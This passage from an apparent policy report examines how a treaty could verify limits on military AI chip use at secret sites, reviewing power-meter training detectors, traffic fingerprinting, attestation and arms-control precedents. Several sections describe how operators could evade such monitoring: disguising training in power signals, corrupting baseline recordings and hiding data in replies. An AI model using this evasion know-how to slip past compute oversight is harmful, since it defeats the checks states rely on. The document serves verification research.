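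Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to the detector, or the mixed updates that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with. Detectors also may not transfer well. When Kimpson tried the two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one detected none of the training that was hardest to spot, and the other classified all prompt reading as training.

**A meter outside the building.** The operators of a secret site would probably prefer a slower meter, further from the chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, and the whole site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that can follow this rhythm, even as it drifts, from only two readings a second.

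In simulations, the software caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

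Kimpson and colleagues have not tried this on a real data centre. Their simulated training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work, and they treated smaller training jobs as part of the normal background. Their results therefore do not show that the meter would detect training on a tenth of a government's chips. Any other work with a regular one-second cycle could set it off.

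A secret site that only generated attempts for reinforcement learning elsewhere could pass all of these tests.

### Showing how much inference a site does

The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, which makes it hard to enforce a budget of operations with a power meter. An inspector would divide the total energy used by the energy per operation to get the number of operations. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the most energy-intensive kind of operation and 0.8 for the least. The energy per operation depends mainly on the number format and also on the values that the chip multiplies.

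A cheating operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues compared honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. When declared work took up about a fifth of the chip's capacity, they hid further work equal to 41% of capacity. When it took up 10%, they hid 19%, nearly twice the declared work. They calculated that the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, a figure that exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit, partly because it assumes hidden work takes only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing.

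Inspectors could set a tighter limit on hidden work if they also re-ran the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could assume that the hidden work involved a real language model. Under the strictest conditions, the limit fell to 5.9% of capacity. But chips doing inference often run far below their peak. If they run at 10% of peak, as assumed earlier for the imaginary exempt site, the formula still allows hidden work of about 4% of capacity, or two-fifths as much as the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues add that no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and that re-running adds almost nothing without one.

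**Fingerprints of network traffic.** In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data.
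2. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the declared model really produced those replies.

The device would also overwrite unused fields in the traffic and release it on a fixed schedule, so that an operator could not smuggle out results in the fields or the timing. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of records. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96% of the time, however many records there were in total.

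The method works only if hidden work is of little use unless its results leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for sites that serve outside customers, and they acknowledge that a tap at the outer boundary does not directly prevent hidden work inside. A classified network may have hardly any outside traffic. If the boundary surrounds the whole network, analysts could send the chips a million prompts without any of them crossing the tap. Inspectors could instead draw the boundary around the chips alone, so that every prompt crossed it. Even then, thousands of AI agents could work inside the boundary for weeks and send out only a two-page report.

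Taps on the cables between chips would show more, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe them in later work. They have not yet built the outer device, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The operator would also have to store every prompt and reply for as long as inspectors might ask for them, whereas classified systems often erase them when a session ends. An archive of all of an intelligence agency's prompts would be a very attractive target for spies.

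**Re-running a sample.** The traffic design relies on somebody repeating the computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines re-running with power meters in a method called "compute accounting". Inspectors re-run a sample to check that the declared records are true, add up the computation in all the records, and compare the total with what the chips could have done, as estimated from the meter readings. A large gap would point to undeclared work.

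Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because tiny rounding differences can change a reply. An operator can hide data in replies by passing off deliberate changes as rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, even if computations are re-run as a check. They cite recent software that gives identical results on the same hardware and settings, which would remove most of this opportunity to hide data.

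The larger problem for a classified site is finding someone who can re-run a secret prompt. The government's own staff have clearance, but they work for the state under suspicion, and foreign inspectors cannot see the prompt. If the government offered only harmless prompts for checking, it could hide forbidden work among the rest. A rule that let it withhold 5% of its records would let it hide up to 5% of its recorded work.

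Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard together. The inspected site would send its records there in encrypted form. The centre would confirm that they matched the fingerprints taken earlier, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Neither side could read the other's data, and the inspecting side could keep its tests secret so the operator could not prepare for them. But a government would still have to send its secrets to a facility its rival had helped to build. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to produce a realistic plan for such a centre.

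**Attestation by secure hardware.** A chip could also produce evidence of what software it runs. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it signs a fingerprint of its software with this key, and anyone with the maker's matching public key can check the signature. If the approved software counted tokens and blocked model training, a signed report could help show that the chip was doing both. To stop the operator from replaying an old report, inspectors would send in a fresh random number for the chip to include. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the number in and the report out.

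Some leading AI chips can already do this as part of "confidential computing", which also hides data from the machine's owner. Harack and colleagues think governments could use it fairly soon for a significant share of AI chips. They also call for research into whether it can resist extremely sophisticated attacks. A military that owned the chips would have plenty of time and equipment to extract a key.

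China would also have to trust keys that Nvidia, an American company, had put into the Pentagon's chips. The United States would face the same problem with Huawei. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

New chips with built-in meters would take years to develop and put into use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software.

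### Showing that a site has no forbidden use

Whether a site is obeying a ban on certain uses depends on what is in its prompts and answers. In principle, an agreed program could read every exchange inside a sealed machine and report only how many broke the rules.

Writing that program would be very difficult. A question about where a lorry will be tomorrow could be for supply planning or target selection. Operators could use code words, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. An officer could also take a permitted answer to another system, which the program would not monitor, and use it there to choose a target.

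Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A government could therefore follow the rules at its declared site and do the forbidden work on a few chips elsewhere.

A secret site might be able to prove a narrower claim, that its model has no connection to a system that controls weapons. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the cables. This would help verify a ban on AI controlling weapons directly, but not a ban on AI choosing targets, because a person could carry a list of targets from the model to the weapons system by hand.

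### A device that both sides trust

Several of these methods need a machine that handles secrets but reveals only a result. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem, because they may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A detector can recognise plutonium by its radiation, but the full measurements would also reveal details of the weapon's design. An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box that shows only a green or a red light. The computer either tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compares the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a known warhead.

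The host fears that the box will store or transmit the secret measurements, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. If the inspectors take the box home to examine it after use, they may take the secrets too, but if they leave it with the host, the host may tamper with it.

The two sides can reduce the problem by building several identical boxes and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also use simple parts. In 2019 the researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip is so old that its designers are very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat at warhead inspections.

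A box that reads a current probe could be almost as simple. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly make such devices in factories that use older technology. A machine that re-runs a large language model needs modern AI chips, which neither side can fully examine. The network device avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

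To trust the template, inspectors also have to know that the object they measured was a real warhead. Kimpson likens the recording of permitted work to this template, and showed how easily an operator could corrupt the recording. Part of the recording sets the threshold for an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work in that part, the monitor missed all of the training that was hardest to spot. It raised no extra alarms and still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault.

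Inspectors would therefore need to make sure that nobody was training a model during the recording, which is hard if they are not allowed to know what the site runs. One recording would also not be enough, because software that used a recording from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days. The Pentagon wants new models on its networks within 30 days of their release, and each might need a new recording.

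### Whether a secure facility would admit sensors

A government might refuse even a sensor that both sides had checked. American rules keep phones and other unapproved electronics out of rooms that hold the most secret intelligence. The TEMPEST standards limit the electrical and radio emissions from which a spy could reconstruct data, and a rival's probe on the power cable would collect such emissions.

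A probe installed to detect training might also help a rival steal the model or read the prompts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical emissions. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active.

A slow meter outside the fence would be easier to accept. At two readings a second, it would collect about 100,000 times fewer readings than Kimpson's probe, though it would still show when the site was busy. An information barrier could hide that too by releasing only a daily yes or no, which is close to what Daley means by filterability. The MIRI draft offers more automated checks at sensitive sites, which also assumes that devices like this will exist.

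The host could also move the chips. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine before a military took them to an undisclosed place. The monitoring equipment would have to travel with the container and report without revealing where it was.

### Combining the methods

No single method is reliable enough against a government that is determined to cheat, so most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

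- security features inside AI chips, such as attestation
- taps on the network between chips
- physical sensors, such as power meters, with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer is meant to detect a violation largely independently of the others. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. At a secret site, however, the same security service might approve the devices, escort the inspectors and vet the staff. A government that could defeat one layer would then have a better chance of defeating the others, so the chance of all three missing a violation would be higher.

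Baker and colleagues designed the layers for operations that use thousands of chips over several months. Many classified systems may be smaller, and Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could fall within the margin of error of physical sensors and go undetected. Chip features and network taps might still work at that scale.

Estimates differ on how soon these methods could be ready. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, even if armed forces use the systems for secret work.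 Their forecast depends partly on the neutral data centre, which nobody has yet planned in detail.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* is more pessimistic about the present. Of its 20 mechanisms for governing inference, 15 build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Most depend on the operator's willingness to cooperate.

| Claim | Best available evidence | Prospects at a secret site |
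|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | Seals and a power meter | Provable now at a large site that admits inspectors |
| They are not training | Slow cables and a meter outside the building | Needs trials at real sites; small training jobs could escape |
| They stay within an inference budget | Network taps, re-running and attestation together | Needs years of development and a place to re-run secret work |
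| They have no forbidden use | Inspection of cables to weapons systems | No known method for most uses |

A treaty could limit inference without measuring it by requiring a government to keep some of its chips switched off. If inspectors sealed half the chips at the imaginary 10,000-chip site, its output would fall from about 5 million tokens a second to 2.5 million, assuming the remaining chips worked as before.

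Sealing some of the chips would limit capacity but not the exact number of tokens, because the operators could recover some of the loss by using a smaller model or running the other chips harder. It would also leave about $150 million worth of the government's chips idle. The government might break the seals in a war, but a working meter would reveal this to the other side.

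## How earlier treaties have handled military secrecy

Inspectors can seal chips or read a meter at a secret site only if the government lets them in. The three positions on an inference limit also differ on whether governments would ever allow this, and the best evidence comes from older treaties. Armed forces have let foreign inspectors into missile bases and chemical weapons depots, but what they opened depended heavily on what the inspectors were there to count.

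### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, and the last declared stockpile was gone by 2023. While the United States and Russia destroyed their stocks, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent years at their military sites. Both governments had already decided to give up these weapons, so they had fewer secrets left to protect there.

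A challenge inspection requires much more of the host. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, "declared or undeclared", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The convention gives the host no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own.

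Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure:

1. The accusing state explains its suspicion to the OPCW and names the site. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land.
2. The host accepts the proposed boundary around the site or, within 24 hours of the landing, offers a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after that, the host's boundary stands.
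3. The host records every vehicle that leaves until the inspectors reach the boundary and take over. They may check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.
4. The inspectors enter the site no later than 108 hours after landing.
5. They have 84 hours to finish, unless the host agrees to more. Their report covers what they found and how far the host cooperated.

Inside the boundary, "managed access" applies, so the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances. It may ask the inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspicion, for example by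 lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

These rules would work quite well for a cap on the number of chips, because a host could clear the desks, turn off the screens and still let inspectors pick racks at random and read the serial numbers. They would work badly for a limit on how chips are used, because they let the host cover computers and log them off. Computers are incidental in a chemical plant, but at an AI site they are what inspectors have come to examine.

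The timetable is also too slow for AI. A host may have five days between learning the location and giving inspectors access. Chemical agents can leave traces in pipes and soil for much longer, but an operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds and erase the logs. The imaginary site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under three days. The resulting model might take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and the inspectors have no right to search people who leave.

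Nobody knows how well a challenge inspection would work against an unwilling host. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members have asked for other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating. Governments may also have worried that the accused state would demand an inspection in return, or that inspectors would arrive too late and clear a guilty state.

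Some members have prepared poorly for an inspection. By May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. A refusal would probably break the convention, but Congress wanted the option. States have agreed to managed access at secret sites, but none has yet had to grant it to a rival that demanded it.

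### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. All other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. The treaty therefore provides no precedent for requiring the United States or China to open a military nuclear site.

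Even the other members have an exception for military uses. Their inspection agreements follow a 1972 model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153, which covers material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of inspection for a military purpose other than weapons, chiefly to fuel submarines. According to InDepthNews, the countries that pushed for the word "peaceful" in the treaty also helped to get paragraph 14 into the model text.

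The IAEA's text attaches four conditions:

- The state informs the agency and confirms that the material will not go into weapons and that no earlier promise restricts it to peaceful use.
- The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
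- The agency's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting. It must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

Paragraph 14 thus combines an exemption with a declared total, much like the idea that a government could declare one figure for all its military chips without saying where they are or what they run.

No country has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 in more than 50 years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. The six states that already operate nuclear submarines did not need one, because five are the recognised nuclear powers and the sixth, India, never joined the treaty. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now negotiating with the IAEA.

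Australia's case has caused the most argument. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping it acquire eight submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. According to objections circulated by the IAEA, the fuel amounts to 4 tonnes, enough for 160 bombs, or about 20 per submarine.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) calls paragraph 14 a loophole. Australia is due to receive its reactors as complete welded units, and it has promised not to open the reactor cores or enrich uranium. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. He finds little evidence that the IAEA's members know much about the reactors or the fuel, more than four years after the plan became public.

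The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines and that the IAEA's board will receive Australia's arrangement once it is ready (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, while the United States insisted that the agency already had the authority to negotiate (VOA, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). A treaty that exempted military AI could lead to similar disputes, because states can agree that an exemption exists and still disagree about who sets its terms.

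South Korea has a practical reason to satisfy the IAEA. A foreign ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the agency went badly. Countries that sell AI chips could use the same leverage over foreign military buyers. It would not work on the United States, where most of the leading chip designers are, and would weaken against China as Huawei's output grew.

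Uranium is much easier to account for than inference. Inspectors can measure the fuel before it goes into a submarine and after it comes out, and calculate how much the reactor should have used. If 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, were missing, the figures should show a gap. Inspectors could count the chips that returned from an exempt site, but the chips would carry no reliable record of what they had run.

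### Missiles

The strongest evidence that rivals will open secret military sites comes from two missile treaties. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by mid-1991.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with site diagrams, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors first checked the list and later watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the five after that.

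Two further measures dealt with missiles that were hard to tell apart. The Soviet Union made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory at Votkinsk and checked anything leaving it that was large enough to be the banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters up to six times a year at American request so that satellites could photograph what was inside.

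New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data every six months, gave every missile a unique identifier and notified each other when missiles moved. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile.

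The inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried when they arrived at a missile base. They chose one missile, and the host's crew opened it. The host could cover each warhead, so the inspectors could count the objects without learning their design.

Choosing missiles at random made a few inspections likely to catch widespread cheating. If a government had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten inspections in a year would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them. If it had cheated on only 1% of its missiles, the chance would have fallen to about 10%, but the government would also have gained much less from cheating.

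The same method could check a declared list of AI sites. Inspectors would choose a site and a few racks, and the host would cover everything except the serial numbers. This would test whether the declared figures were true but would not reveal a site missing from the list. The two sides relied mainly on satellites to find hidden missiles, but satellites are much less likely to find a small computing site.

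New START let each side keep a lot hidden. It did not cover stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although many could carry more. Negotiators accepted this crude figure because a more accurate one would have required inspecting weapons stores. A cap on H100-equivalents would be a similar compromise, since it would apply regardless of what each chip does.

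Both treaties have ended. INF inspections stopped on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases it was helping Ukraine attack. Washington denied helping with the attacks, but his complaint matches Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections become harder to accept when a rival might use the information in a war. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

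Missiles resemble chips more than they resemble inference. A missile is large, lasts for decades, has one purpose and can be used only once, so inspectors can learn a lot about the threat by counting missiles. A model can answer millions of prompts for different users in one day, with no visible difference between a permitted answer and a forbidden one. The work in question might have ended weeks before an inspector arrived, even with only 24 hours' notice.

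### The test ban of 1963

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

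Daley describes both quotas, three visits and seven, as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a technical calculation. As an invented example, if instruments left 50 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three visits chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better in practice by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota could have guaranteed that they found the test.

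American opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which would make the tremor much weaker. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity in secret and contain the other evidence. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Disguised training could play the same role in talks on AI, because researchers have shown that some disguises work on a single chip but have not tested them at a full-size site.

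Most of the weapons testing that followed stayed hidden. The Soviet Union continued testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992. The treaty ended nearly all American and Soviet fallout, which the public feared most, so supporters of a military exemption can still claim it as a success. But it did little to slow the arms race, and a limit on civilian inference might do as little to slow military AI.

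The refusal of access did not last. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two countries agreed on inspection rules that allowed such measurements under a treaty capping the size of underground tests. Experts from many countries spent two decades developing and testing the methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted. That treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring stations are running. Daley draws hope from the joint testing but warns that 20 years is too long for AI.

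An underground nuclear test, like AI inference, produces a signal that outsiders could mistake for something innocent. But a test shakes the ground once and leaves radioactive debris at a fixed spot, so inspectors can drill for evidence months later. Inference leaves them nothing comparable to examine unless the operator has kept records.

### Military emissions

Climate agreements have dealt with military activity mainly by requiring little information about it. Governments estimate their emissions from fuel use by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by a standard factor, which does not require identifying who burned it. But a separate figure for military fuel could reveal how much an army trains, flies and sails, much as a classified site's token count could reveal how busy its analysts are.

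The Pentagon worried about emissions limits during the negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The conference that adopted the protocol decided that countries' national totals would not include emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping, including some military fuel, also stayed outside the totals. The United States won these concessions but never ratified the protocol.

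The Paris Agreement of 2015 did not carry over a special rule for armed forces, but it did not require states to include them in their targets either. The reporting guidelines have a category in which governments can report military fuel, but a government may merge that figure with others to protect confidential information, and many report little or nothing separately. In 2022 two research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated that armed forces caused about 5.5% of global emissions. They extrapolated from the few countries with usable data, so the true share could be quite different.

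Military fuel use resembles inference more closely than missiles do. Burning fuel is a continuous activity, soldiers and civilians use much the same products, and nobody can tell who produced the exhaust gas once it is in the atmosphere. Just as emissions can be estimated from the amount of fuel burned, a treaty body could estimate inference by multiplying the number of chips by their hours of use.

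Under the climate rules, fuel that an army buys at home may appear in the national total without a label. A country that reports all its fuel therefore includes its army's fuel without revealing the amount. A cap on all of a country's chips could work the same way, with military chips included in the total but not listed separately. Inspectors would still have to check that total, and a government could leave secret sites out of it. Climate officials have less reason to worry about such omissions, because hiding emissions does not give a country a military advantage.

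### Evaluating a state as a whole

Under the treaties described so far, inspectors mostly check particular sites or objects. The IAEA also judges whether everything it knows about a country fits together. It moved towards this approach after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking the country's declared material.

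The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and information from other sources, such as news, satellite images and tips from other governments. Analysts compare this information and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. To go undetected, a false report has to agree with evidence that the state does not control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes adapting this method to AI.

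Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and discussed three of them in detail:

- A database of public information would be the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version searches for new material twice a day, labels it by country and facility, and passes it to analysts who confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports rate as moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish some information about their models.
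- Full hardware inventories rate as least feasible for now. They would list the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at each data centre, and would require a central body with the power to demand them.

The ranking is awkward for an inference limit, because a cap on chips depends most on the inventories. Krawec also writes mainly about commercial developers, and a secret military site would be harder still. The database could still help with such sites by bringing together Chinese purchase notices, American contract awards, customs records and pictures of new power lines. If a government declared 50,000 military chips and the other evidence suggested 200,000, its rivals would know to ask about the difference.

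The IAEA's rules on confidentiality may be as useful as its tools. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not pass what it learns about a country to other states, apart from limited information for its board. If a state regards a facility's design as especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises without taking copies away. A chip register could work the same way, with the list of military sites locked in the host's capital and open to inspectors on request. Unlike INFCIRC/153, the MIRI draft gives the United States and China everything the inspectors receive.

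Whole-state evaluation has mostly been used to check civilian nuclear programmes in countries without nuclear weapons. At a closed military site, evaluators would have no information from inspectors and would have to rely on the state's own claims and whatever outsiders could find. The IAEA's experience with Iraq shows the risk of relying on a state's claims, and outsiders could find little about a small air-gapped site.

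### What the precedents support

| Agreement | What states counted or checked | What stayed hidden | Likeness to AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks; any suspected site, in principle | Covered equipment, papers and computers | Weak: chemicals leave residue |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | Total quantity and type of exempt fuel | The reactor and its use | Good for chips, weak for inference |
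| INF and New START | Missiles, launchers and some warheads | Warhead design and stored weapons | Good for chips, weak for inference |
| Test ban of 1963 | Tests above ground and under water, from a distance | Underground tests | Partial: ambiguous signals |
| Kyoto and Paris | Fuel use, mostly as national totals | Much military fuel | Fairly close: continuous and dual-use |

Supporters of an exemption can cite the most precedents. Governments left underground tests, submarine fuel and much of their military emissions out of agreements that they still considered worth having. But the exemption for submarine fuel, paragraph 14, is better designed because it requires a state to report how much nuclear material it has taken out of inspection. The climate agreements have no firm reporting rule for military emissions, and after almost 30 years nobody knows how much the world's armed forces emit.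 The record therefore supports an exemption that requires governments to declare a total more than one that doesn't.

The missile treaties are the best evidence for special inspections. American and Russian officers repeatedly visited each other's nuclear bases, where covers over the warheads protected the most sensitive secrets. These visits are strong evidence that a general staff can accept a rival's inspectors. But the officers agreed only to a count of large objects at known places. That supports a cap on chips at declared sites. It gives very little support to a token budget or a ban on certain uses, because inspectors would have to know what the machines were computing. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to that kind of access, but its challenge inspections remain untested.

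These five cases give weaker support to confidence-building measures, partly because four of them rest on binding obligations. New START does show that information exchange can outlast inspections. For almost three years after inspections stopped, the two governments kept sending each other data and notices, and Washington still relied partly on them to judge Russia's forces. But those reports covered missiles that satellites could also see, the treaty's limits were still in force, and nine years of inspections had given each side some reason to believe the other's figures. Voluntary returns on secret AI would start without any of these advantages, and the poor record of the germ weapons returns is probably a better guide than New START to what they would contain.
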